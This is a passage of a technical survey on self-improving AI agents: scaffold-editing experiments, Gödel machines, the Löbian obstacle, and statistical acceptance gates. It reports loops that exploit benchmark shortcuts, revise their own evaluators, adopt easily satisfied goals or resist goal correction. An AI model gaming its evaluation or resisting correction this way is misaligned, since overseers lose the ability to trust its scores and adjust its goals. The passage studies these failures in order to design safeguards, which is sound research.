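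If they are right, that share should level off higher when a scaffold adds new abilities, and only the fourth scaffold could raise the level during a run. If the share is the same for all four, these scaffolds don't enlarge the reachable set. If gains decline under every scaffold as they do for human programmers, ordinary editing habits would explain the data.

### The same loop with strong and weak models

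An older experiment shows how much the model matters. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with an "improver", a short program that asks a language model for better versions of some code and returns the one that scores highest. They then had the improver rewrite its own code:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

Here $I_t$ is the improver after *t* rounds and *L* is the language model, which never changes. The score $\hat{u}$ is the average quality of the solutions an improver produces when it improves code for a set of other tasks.

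The main task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program receives ten-bit strings, each labelled by whether a hidden subset of its bits has an odd sum, with some labels wrong, and has to predict the correct labels of new strings. Average performance on new instances of the puzzle rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

One of the better GPT-4 improvers also beat the original on five tasks it hadn't trained on. It scored 75.1 percent on 3SAT, a standard logic problem, compared with 21.2 percent for the original. On an assignment problem, the difference was only 1.5 points.

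Zelikman and colleagues note that a single run can get worse even with GPT-4. An improver that does well on other tasks may be worse at improving itself, and random variation in the scores can make the loop choose the wrong version. The experiment shows that the same founder and update procedure can improve with one model and decline with another. These models are now several generations old, so we can't infer from it which current models are strong enough.

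### Writing a good edit and benefiting from it

A weak model could fail in such a loop because it writes bad edits or because it uses good ones poorly. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by having one model edit the scaffold and another solve the tasks. They used seven models and three benchmarks.

The choice of editor made little difference in absolute terms, with average gains from the best and worst editors at most 3.1 points apart on each benchmark. Stronger models were not consistently better editors. On SkillsBench, edits by Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, raised scores by 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. But because these gains are small, a gap of a few points can mean that one editor's gain is more than double another's.

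Which model used the edits mattered more. On SWE-bench, the edits raised the score of Qwen3-235B, a mid-range model, by up to 19.3 points. The weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points and Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Opus had less room to improve. Qwen3-32B had plenty of room, but it loaded the available skills only about 25 percent of the time, compared with about 96 percent for strong models, and it followed the skills' instructions less and less closely as a task went on.

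In many loops, the same model does the tasks and rewrites the scaffold. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, gave four models a 49-line scaffold and let each rewrite its own over five rounds. On new tasks from the same five benchmarks, GLM-5.3 gained 5.3 points and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain is unlikely to be luck, because three separate runs each gained more than 4.5 points. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna did worse than with the original scaffold. The loop's gate checked that a new scaffold would run and wasn't too long, but not that it scored higher, so nothing prevented this decline.

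*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) let a single frozen model rewrite its scaffold and its strategy for rewriting the scaffold. Progress rose by 15 to 39 points on four text-based games of moderate difficulty, but not at all on NetHack, a much harder game. Zhou describes gains as limited by the model's ability and the quality of the feedback. Both limits may have applied on NetHack, since an agent that hardly ever makes progress gets little information about which edits help. Letting the model rewrite its strategy did not overcome either limit.

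### Scaffold edits compared with extra attempts

A loop that edits scaffolds uses many model calls, and an agent would also solve more tasks if it tried each one several times. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches with the same budget of five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The table gives averages over three models.

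| Use of the budget | Score without tests to guide the agent | Tasks solved in at least one of five attempts, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five successive revisions of the answer | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One scaffold revised for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Scaffold revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

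Editing a shared scaffold performed worst of the four ways of spending the budget, with or without tests. Without tests, it did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original scaffold.

A better scaffold may have an advantage that this comparison leaves out, because later tasks can reuse it without repeated attempts at each one. If the support agent made five attempts at each of its 300 daily tickets, it would need 1,200 extra runs every day. Comparing two sets of skill files on 200 tickets each night takes 400 runs, plus the rewrite. But this advantage matters only if the new scaffold also helps with new tasks. When Wang and colleagues edited the scaffold on 45 tasks, chose a version using another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34, the average score was 63.2 percent both before and after the edits.

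The result was different for long games with detailed feedback. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to discover the rules by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could revise its scaffold during a game and 43.3 when it could only revise its play. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2 and 21.1 under the same conditions. Some of the gain came from tools that the agents wrote, such as one that compares two frames of a game. Scaffold edits seem to help most when the agent lacks a tool it needs and can quickly see whether a new one works. The edits were specific to each game, so the results don't show that gains would carry over to other games.

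*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu et al., 2026) introduced a way to divide a gain into parts by running the original scaffold with as much computing power as the new one uses, and the new scaffold with any benchmark-specific shortcuts disabled. Suppose a score rises from 40 to 70. If the original scaffold reaches 45 with the extra computing power, that power accounts for 5 points of the gain. If the new scaffold falls to 52 without its shortcuts, they account for another 18. The remaining 7 points may reflect real improvement.

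In the 21 settings with a clear gain, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54 percent of the gain and extra computing power for 14 percent. That leaves at most about a third as improvement that could carry over to other tasks, and the true share may be smaller because the researchers could remove only the shortcuts they found. The results varied widely by benchmark. On SWE-bench, most of the gain remained after correcting for shortcuts and extra computing power, although two of the evolved scaffolds there did worse than the original on new tasks.

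In one household simulation, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the scaffold of a very small model. The program grew from 66 to 503 lines and solved every task in the set, but it no longer called the small model. Instead, it used rules Opus had written for where to look for each object. The weights of the model that does the tasks may therefore not limit the system's performance when another model edits the scaffold, because the editing model can add its own knowledge as code.

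*Self-Harness* (2026), by contrast, reports that scaffold edits raised scores in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, both on the tasks that guided the edits and on a second set. The largest gain was on AppWorld, where GLM-5 rose from 44.4 to 85.0 percent. The gate rejected edits that improved scores on one set but lowered them on the other, so it appears to have used both sets. If so, the second set isn't a fully independent test, though gains this consistent are hard to explain by luck alone.

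### When each gain speeds up the next

For gains to compound, a better agent must also be better at improving itself. A simple model shows how strong this effect has to be. Let *A* be ability on a scale with no maximum, such as the number of tickets per mistake relative to the founder's:

$$A_{k+1} = A_k + 0.1\,A_k^{\,\varphi}$$

The exponent φ is the return. If ability rises by 1 percent, the next gain grows by about φ percent. The founder has an ability of 1, so the first round adds 10 percent whatever the value of φ. At the critical value, φ = 1, every round adds 10 percent.

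| Round | Return of 0.5 | Return of 1 | Return of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 53 |
| 30 | 6.1 | 17 | 6,000,000,000,000,000 |

Below the critical return, the agent keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each round. Above it, the percentage rises every round and growth soon becomes explosive. The last figure is unrealistic because no real loop could keep a return of 1.5 for that long. The rows for rounds 10 and 20 are more useful in practice. After ten rounds the three loops are still fairly close, so noisy scores could easily hide the differences between them in a short pilot.

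Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same idea to AI research as a whole. Their return, which they call the total elasticity, has two parts:

$$\mathcal{E} = \varepsilon_{\text{past}} + \varepsilon_{\text{research}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{capability}}$$

The first term measures how past discoveries affect the pace of new ones. It is below 1 if new ideas become harder to find relative to what researchers already know, and studies of industries from farming to computer chips put it well below 1. The product describes the loop through AI, in which better algorithms make AI models more capable and more capable models speed up the search for algorithms. Without more people or computing power, progress accelerates only if the total exceeds 1.

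With invented values of 0.4 for the first term, 0.8 for research and 0.5 for capability, the total is 0.8, and growth slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and the 0.8 rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1, and growth accelerates. Because research and capability are multiplied together, a low value for either can stop the acceleration. This could happen if people still have to do some of the research, or if experiments need computing power that isn't available. Even fully automating research therefore doesn't guarantee an acceleration.

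Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the feedback is now, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In their model, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, based on how much AI engineers report being sped up. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is probably not under way, but that the feedback is getting stronger and could pass the threshold soon.

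Both numbers are rough, as the economists acknowledge. The 9 percent depends on engineers' reports of their own speed, and the 15 percent depends on a model with several uncertain inputs. Even if the correct value were above the threshold, we couldn't tell from it how fast AI would improve, because improvements take time to feed back into research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its growth model, along with the strength of the feedback and the rate at which further progress gets harder. The twenty rounds in the table above would take less than three weeks at one night each, but ten years at six months each.

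The estimate covers an industry in which people use AI to develop new models, so it doesn't apply directly to one agent that edits its own scaffold. The closest evidence for that kind of loop is whether better agents write better edits. Lin and colleagues found almost no such link across models, which suggests a weak return. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results are more favourable, since its scores rose further when improved agents did the editing, but the founding agent's edits alone produced most of the gain on SWE-bench. The score was also a percentage, so it could not have shown gains that kept growing.

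## Accepting a change because it has been proved safe

An acceptance gate can require a mathematical proof instead of a higher score. If the first version has a safety property, and the gate admits only candidates with a correct proof that they have it too, then every later version will have it, however long the loop runs and however many bad edits the model proposes. With tests, a small risk in each round builds up over the life of the loop. Proofs are harder to use, because someone has to state the property exactly and something has to find the proofs.

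### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to the whole machine, including itself. The machine also stores axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. They describe its hardware, its initial code, its rewards and costs, and whatever its designers know about the environment.

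The machine judges a rewrite by its utility function, which in the standard case is

$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \,\Big|\, s, Env\right]$$

Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* is the state of the environment, *r* is the reward at each step, and μ is the probability distribution that governs the environment. The utility is the total reward the machine can expect between now, *t*, and the end of its lifetime, *T*. Time spent finding proofs counts against this total. Designers can substitute another goal, such as the best worst-case result, if they can state it formally.

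The proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. Each of these programs can add only an axiom, a recorded observation of the machine's state, or a step that follows by a rule of logic, so a false step can't enter a proof unless the axioms are wrong. The searcher shares out its time according to a probability fixed in advance for each program, and doubles the total time in every phase. Its goal is to prove, for a rewrite it has prepared, that

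$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{don't switch at time } t_1)$$

If it finds a proof before $t_1$, the machine runs the rewrite at that time.

Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, in a narrower sense than the phrase suggests. A machine that doesn't switch continues its search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. Suppose a machine with 30 days left finds a rewrite that earns 5 extra points a day, or 150 in total. If it waits, it will find one tomorrow that earns 8 extra points a day, or 232 over the remaining 29 days. The machine should therefore reject today's rewrite if adopting it would end the search. If the search would continue, the machine should switch, because it can earn 5 points today and still adopt the better rewrite tomorrow, for a total of 237.

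An accepted rewrite is thus better than waiting, given the utility function, the axioms and the current searcher. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. It doesn't guarantee that the searcher will find a rewrite, or that no better program exists.

### Why no practical agent runs it

Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The Gödel machine must therefore ignore some good rewrites because it can't prove they are good. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because people can't do much about a rewrite either if nobody can prove its value. But people often adopt changes because they test well, and the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its SWE-bench score that way.

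Search time is a more serious obstacle. Schmidhuber's guarantee that the search is fast holds only up to a constant factor, equal to one divided by the probability of the program that writes the proof. With ten equally likely instructions, a program of 30 instructions has a probability of 1 in $10^{30}$. The searcher may need about $10^{30}$ steps before it runs that program's first step, which would take some 30 trillion years at a billion steps per second. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but the original searcher would first have to find a proof that justifies the rewrite.

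We also can't write the axioms for an agent built on a language model. For the support agent, they would have to describe how customers react to replies and how billions of weights turn a skill file into a reply. Schmidhuber allows axioms about probabilities, so a proof can concern expected reward, but someone still has to supply a set of possible worlds that includes the real one.

Practical systems named after the Gödel machine don't require proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, try to approximate the optimal self-improving machine with coding agents. They found that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement, so they base their measure of that potential on the idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. Like Schmidhuber's inequality, this measure concerns the value of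 a change for all later changes, but it uses test results as evidence.

### The step that fails

An agent that relies on proofs has trouble approving its own successor, even with unlimited time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, studied this problem in the 2010s. If an agent could predict every action of a smarter successor, it would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor in general terms. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces the name Vingean reflection for this kind of reasoning.

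*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a simple agent to show where the reasoning fails. The agent has a default action for every situation. An untrusted component may suggest another action, together with a proof in a formal system *T* that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the default action if it isn't. Anyone who trusts *T* can see that this agent does at least as well as it would by always taking the default action.

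Now suppose the suggestion is to replace the agent with a successor of the same design. The agent could approve this with the following argument:

1. The successor's default actions would do at least as well as the agent's current default.
2. In every situation, the successor either takes its default action or takes one that *T* proves to be at least as good. The agent can establish this from the successor's code.
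3. Whatever *T* proves about these actions is true.
4. The successor will therefore do at least as well as the agent's current default.

The agent can't prove step 3. Writing $\Box_T\varphi$ for "*T* proves φ", the step requires

$$T \vdash \Box_T\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

for every statement φ of the form "this action is at least as good as the default". According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, if *T* proves this implication for some φ, then *T* proves φ itself. A system that vouched for all its own proofs about actions would therefore prove that every action is at least as good as the default, however harmful. If φ is "0 = 1", the implication amounts to a claim that *T* is consistent, and Gödel showed that a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Researchers call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

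Some proof gates avoid the obstacle. An agent can always check a given proof, but the obstacle arises when it must approve in advance all the proofs its successor will accept. A fixed gate that checks each candidate for one property, such as a limit on refunds, doesn't need to approve future proofs, provided the loop can't edit the gate. The obstacle matters when the loop may replace its gate, or when the value of a change depends on what later gates will accept.

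Fallenstein and Soares find a complication in a simplified version of the Gödel machine. The machine must prove that switching to a rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is, but it can't rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the unchanged machine might happen to find a "proof" in favor of the best possible action and take it. Because the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite does better. This doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which only describes what follows once a proof exists.

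### Too much trust

Adding step 3 as an axiom can make an agent put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an agent that wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or leave itself unchanged. It reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases, so it waits. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent limited to ordinary mathematics can't trust its successor in this way, so it presses the button.

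A weaker proof, that the successor is as reliable as the current agent, is enough for a property that must hold in every round. If people have good reason to believe that the founder is safe, and each change preserves safety, they have good reason to believe that all later versions are safe too. But this proof doesn't ensure that the agent ever achieves anything. An unchanged agent is always as reliable as itself, so the agent can meet this standard in every round and still never press the button.

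### Partial remedies and their price

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) describes agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. Its simplest remedy is a ladder of formal systems. $T_0$ is ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and each $T_{n+1}$ adds the axiom that the proofs of $T_n$ are reliable. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses the weaker $T_6$, but after seven rewrites the loop reaches $T_0$ and can't justify another. Starting higher only delays this, since a loop that started at $T_{365}$ and rewrote itself every night would reach $T_0$ in a year.

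In 2013, Fallenstein found an endless sequence of systems in which each one proves the next trustworthy, so an agent can justify any number of rewrites. This trust covers only claims that a checkable property holds at every step, for example that "up to step ℓ, the agent has paid no refund above its limit". Fallenstein and Soares extend it to comparisons of total expected reward, if the rewards and the weights on future steps are computable. A claim that something will happen eventually, such as the agent pressing the button, doesn't have the required form. Herreshoff had devised an earlier endless sequence, but *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* notes that it leads to the procrastination paradox again.

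Another remedy, model polymorphism, avoids both the countdown and the paradox. The agent proves a claim for a level of the ladder left as a variable, rather than for one fixed level, so its successor doesn't have to start lower down. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, showed how to do this in HOL4, a program for checking proofs. They built a model of the logic inside the logic and, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, showed that certain statements provable in the inner copy are true in the outer one. This requires the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the standard axioms can't prove it exists. Model polymorphism needs an infinite hierarchy of them, so the agent's trust in its successors depends on assumptions it can't check.

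Replacing proofs with probabilities hasn't removed the problem. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and others suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, suggests avoiding infinite sets. Because the universe can hold at most about $10^{120}$ bits, he proposes a logic for finite worlds that is both consistent and complete. Gödel's theorem rules out such a logic only for systems with unlimited arithmetic. But even in a complete logic, a proof may still be too long to find. An agent inside such a universe couldn't check every possible state of it, so it would still need general arguments about its successors.

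MIRI's report concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Nobody has built a self-improving language-model agent using any of these remedies, so the work is most useful for identifying which kinds of self-trust are impossible.

### Whose goals judge the change

The discussion so far has taken the utility function as given. An agent that can edit its goals could judge a change by its present goals or by the goals it would have afterwards. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) compares three ways of valuing the future.

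| Type of agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Foresees how a change alters its later actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have after the change | Yes | Adopts goals that are easy to satisfy |
| Ignorant | Its current ones | No | May make harmful changes out of indifference |
| Realistic | Its current ones | Yes | Keeps acting well by its current goals |

Suppose the support agent's goal is to solve tickets. The hedonistic version can replace this goal with a utility function that gives every outcome the top score of 1, so it no longer needs to solve any tickets. The ignorant version still values solved tickets but assumes that it will act as before whatever it edits. It expects the same result whether it keeps or deletes the refund instructions, so it may do either. The realistic version predicts that it would solve fewer tickets without the instructions,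 so it keeps them.

A loop can unintentionally resemble the hedonistic agent. The system mentioned earlier that revised its own evaluator is an example, because it scored new versions with the revised evaluator. Scoring both the current version and the candidate with the current version's evaluator prevents this within a round, but the evaluator can still change over many rounds if the loop can edit it.

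### When the agent makes mistakes

The reassuring result for the realistic agent assumes perfect rationality. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that it no longer holds for agents with limitations. They study four kinds:

- The agent doesn't always choose the best action.
- Its goals differ somewhat from human values.
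- Its model of the environment is inaccurate.
- It gives the future the wrong weight relative to the present.

In such agents, self-modification can make performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that was aligned with human values can gradually become misaligned.

An example shows how an exponential loss can arise. Suppose an agent values a point in round *t* at $0.9^t$ points today, and its choices may fall short of the best by up to 0.01 points in today's terms. That tolerance allows a change that loses 0.08 points in round 20 or one that loses 0.67 points in round 40. Without self-modification, the agent would choose again in round 40 and lose at most 0.01 points by that round's values, but an edit made today can remove that later choice.

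An agent that gives the wrong weight to the future can do damage even if it never makes a mistake by its own standards. Suppose a change gains 1 point now and loses 5 points in round 20. If the agent discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per round, the later loss counts as only 0.6 points, so it accepts the change. If its designers would use a factor of 0.99, the loss would count as 4.1 points and they would reject the change.

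Exponential decline is possible in these models, but Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will suffer it. Some undated research notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, derive a milder result for one error, an agent's uncertainty about which action its future self will find best. Under the notes' assumptions, this error adds to the final loss but doesn't grow over time. To keep the error from being a permanent obstacle, the agent would have to reduce it toward zero as it learns.

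### What a proof leaves out

A valid proof can also mislead if its premises are false or stop being true. For example, a proof gate could have accepted the permission shortcut described earlier if its axioms included the original permission rules. When the rules changed, the proof would have remained mathematically valid, but the program would have become unsafe. A company that uses proofs therefore has to record which facts each one depends on and withdraw approval when any of those facts changes. Pu and colleagues similarly warn that changing the improvement mechanism may invalidate earlier verification.

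A fixed utility function causes a different problem. Schmidhuber's machine may change its goals, but only if it can prove that the new ones are better by the standard of the old ones. This rule also preserves mistakes in the old goals. If the company first rewards the agent for closed tickets and later wants to reward it for solved ones, the correction will count as a loss by the old measure and the agent will reject it. People therefore need a way to change the goal from outside the loop.

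The specification, which is the formal statement of what the proof must establish, may also omit something important. Suppose the payment code pays the smaller of the requested amount and $100. It is easy to prove that

$$\min(x, 100) \le 100$$

for every request *x*, whatever the language model writes. But the agent could make three payments of $100 on the same ticket without violating the theorem. A better specification would limit the total per ticket, and its proof would need to cover the record of past payments. Even then, an agent that refused every refund would satisfy it. Schmidhuber gives a more extreme case, in which the highest reward comes from repeating one action as fast as possible. His machine may then delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher, and the change is correct by its utility function.

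### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

Language models have made it more practical to ask for proofs, because a model can write both a change and a proof that the change is safe. A small, fixed program then checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model. Lean, a widely used proof checker, does this for mathematics and programs.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) puts Lean inside a self-improvement loop. The agents rewrite the code around Lean, while a fixed part of the system checks that Lean has verified the steps they claim. Over many versions, the agents developed tools to catch invented theorem names and learned to verify some parts of a proof separately. The most successful agents usually wrote a whole proof, checked it with Lean and repaired the errors. The agents improved substantially but remained well below the best hand-designed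 systems, one of which solves 99.2 percent of a standard test set with a different underlying model. Lean guarantees that an accepted theorem is true, but not that a rewritten agent is better or safer than its parent.

Other researchers use Lean to check the theory of self-improving agents. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) includes a checked proof that a sound method of discarding candidates keeps the first correct solution, but it says the theory hasn't been fully formalised. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) also says that a successful run of its Lean files doesn't verify the full paper or show that performance improves.

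For a company with a support agent, proofs are most promising for small pieces of ordinary code. The company could require a machine-checked proof that each edit to the payment function preserves the limit on refunds, and keep the specification and the checker where the loop can't change them. The limit would then hold in every version. There is no similar proof that rewritten skill files leave customers better off, because it would need axioms about the customers and the model. For those files, the gate has to rely on samples of the agent's work.

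## Accepting a change on statistical evidence

A gate that relies on samples will sometimes accept a useless change because the candidate was lucky in its test. A common safeguard is to set the standard so high that a useless change has at most a 5 percent chance of meeting it. This limits the risk from one test, but a loop runs many. If it tests 20 useless changes independently, the chance that at least one passes is

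$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If all the support agent's nightly rewrites were useless, at least one would almost certainly pass within 90 nights, and on average four or five would.

Many loops have no such safeguard and keep any candidate that scores higher. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effect of this rule on small language models that answered mathematics and science questions. Another model proposed edits to the agent's prompt, and the loop judged every edit on the same small set of questions. When no real improvement was available, the loop still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. An audit on other questions found that 72 to 100 percent of the accepted edits brought no gain, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points.

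### Bio-creep

Small losses can also add up when a gate tolerates them. Drug regulators may accept a new drug after a trial shows that it isn't much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with its predecessor, quality can decline step by step, which researchers call bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked whether the same could happen to medical software when its manufacturer updates it without a separate review of each version.

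They simulated updates to a diagnostic program, measuring its sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and worsened the other by at most 5 points. In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating which measure fell. Each update was acceptable, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

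The table gives average sensitivity over 50 runs of each simulation. In the second simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. In the third, each proposed version was 4 points better than the version in use.

| A new version must be acceptable compared with | Slow decline, at the end | Rise and fall, at the end | Steady improvement, average over the run |
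|---|---|---|---|
| (no updates) | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| The founder | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Every approved version, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

Comparing only with the latest version led to bio-creep, with a loss of 7 points. Comparing only with the founder prevented this but worked poorly once the program had improved, because the founder was then too low a standard. The strictest policy avoided both problems and limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points, but it adopted good updates more slowly.

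A similar decline occurred in an agent loop described in *HarnessX* (2026). The gate gave the agent two attempts at each task and rejected any edit that made it fail a task it had previously solved. Five edits of the same type passed, then a sixth caused a 14 percent drop on one benchmark, although no edit had broken the rule. *HarnessX* attributes the drop to interactions between the edits that were too weak for the gate to detect. Allowing two attempts makes such losses harder to detect. If an edit lowers the chance of solving a task from 90 to 70 percent, the chance of solving it at least once in two attempts falls only from 99 to 91 percent.

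### An error budget for the whole loop

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. It also sets an error budget, δ, which limits the probability that the loop ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement. This account follows the revised version of the paper, which sets out the guarantee in four steps.

Let $U(s)$ be the average score of version *s* over all tasks from a fixed source. At attempt *k*, the loop compares the incumbent $s_k$ with a candidate $c_k$. The hypothesis that the test tries to reject is that the candidate is no better:

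$$H_k: \; U(c_k) - U(s_k) \le 0$$

The gate accepts the candidate only if it has a certificate, which is a test result strong enough to reject this hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the test must produce a certificate with probability at most $\alpha_k$, whatever happened in earlier attempts.

The spending rule divides the budget among the attempts:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

With a budget of δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. Since $1/[k(k+1)]$ equals $1/k - 1/(k+1)$, neighbouring terms cancel when we add up the shares, so the total over an endless series of attempts is exactly δ.

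The last step is the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, so

$$\Pr(\text{any false acceptance}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \alpha_k = \delta$$

The union bound doesn't require the attempts to be independent, so the guarantee holds even though each accepted change influences the next proposal. With a budget of 0.05, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every accepted change is a real improvement and the average score never falls. The guarantee doesn't ensure progress, since a gate that rejects everything also satisfies it.

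This argument works only if the loop fixes the candidate before it draws the test tasks and counts every attempt, including failures and attempts it breaks off. A restart must not reset the count. The evaluator, the test data, the gate and the budget records belong to the protected layer. The certificate is weaker than Schmidhuber's proof, because it compares two versions on a stated score and does not account for how the change will affect later searches for improvements.

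Wu and colleagues note that Feng and colleagues' policy already limits the chance of any bad approval if its window is infinitely long, and they don't claim to have invented the statistics.

### A test that can be checked at any time

An ordinary test fixes the number of tasks in advance. If the company checked the results after every ticket and stopped as soon as the candidate was far enough ahead, a useless candidate would have many chances to pass by luck. A betting test allows the company to check after every ticket and stop early.

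The test starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and runs both versions on the same tickets. It ignores a ticket if both versions succeed or both fail. On every other ticket, it stakes a fixed fraction λ of its wealth on the candidate:

$$E \leftarrow \begin{cases} E\,(1+\lambda) & \text{if only the candidate succeeds} \\ E\,(1-\lambda) & \text{if only the incumbent succeeds} \end{cases}$$

If the candidate is no better, each bet is fair at best, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. A gambler who could turn 1 into 20 more than one time in twenty, and then stop, would make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The gate can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20 and keep the risk of error to at most 5 percent, however often anyone checks the wealth.

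With a stake of one half, eight wins in a row bring the wealth to about 26. If the candidate also loses three times, it needs 13 wins to reach the target. An error budget of 0.05 raises the target to 40 at the first attempt, which would take 10 straight wins, and to 2,200 at the tenth, which would take 19.

The stake affects which improvements the test can detect. With a stake of one half, the wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63 percent of the tickets on which the versions differ. A candidate that wins 55 percent is better than the incumbent, but this test will probably reject it. With a smaller stake, the test can detect smaller advantages but takes longer to confirm large ones. Wu and colleagues sometimes divide the starting wealth among several stakes.

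ZayxShawn used a stake of one half and a limit of 5 percent for each candidate. In one experiment, the agent's prompt contained a harmful instruction whose removal would greatly improve its score. The loop that kept every change with a higher score removed the instruction in most runs, but 30 to 42 percent of the changes it accepted brought no gain. The betting gate accepted only the real improvement in all five runs with each of two models. It also used about 18 percent fewer evaluations, because it could stop early when a result was clear.

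An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did equally well in that experiment. The planted gains were also very large, at 57 and 74 points. When a milder instruction left only about 18 points to gain, the betting gate achieved 14. The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so 100 useless candidates could still result in five false acceptances on average.

### What the error budget added in experiments

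Wu and colleagues tested their gate on a program that calculates integrals. The loop could change only the number of intervals into which the program divides each calculation. The score was the share of 36 integrals that the program calculated accurately enough. They ran the loop 2,000 times, with 40 rounds in each run. Every candidate first had to do better than the incumbent on eight screening tasks.

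| Rule for accepting a change | Runs with a false acceptance | Average final score | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at the 5 percent level | None observed | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test within the error budget | None observed | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The gate with the error budget prevented the false acceptances but used about 8.9 times as many paired tests as screening alone. The ordinary 5 percent test for each candidate did just as well with slightly fewer paired tests than the gate. Zero false acceptances in 2,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2 percent. When the program had to meet a stricter standard of accuracy, screening alone made no false acceptances and reached the same final score as the gate with less than a third as many paired tests.

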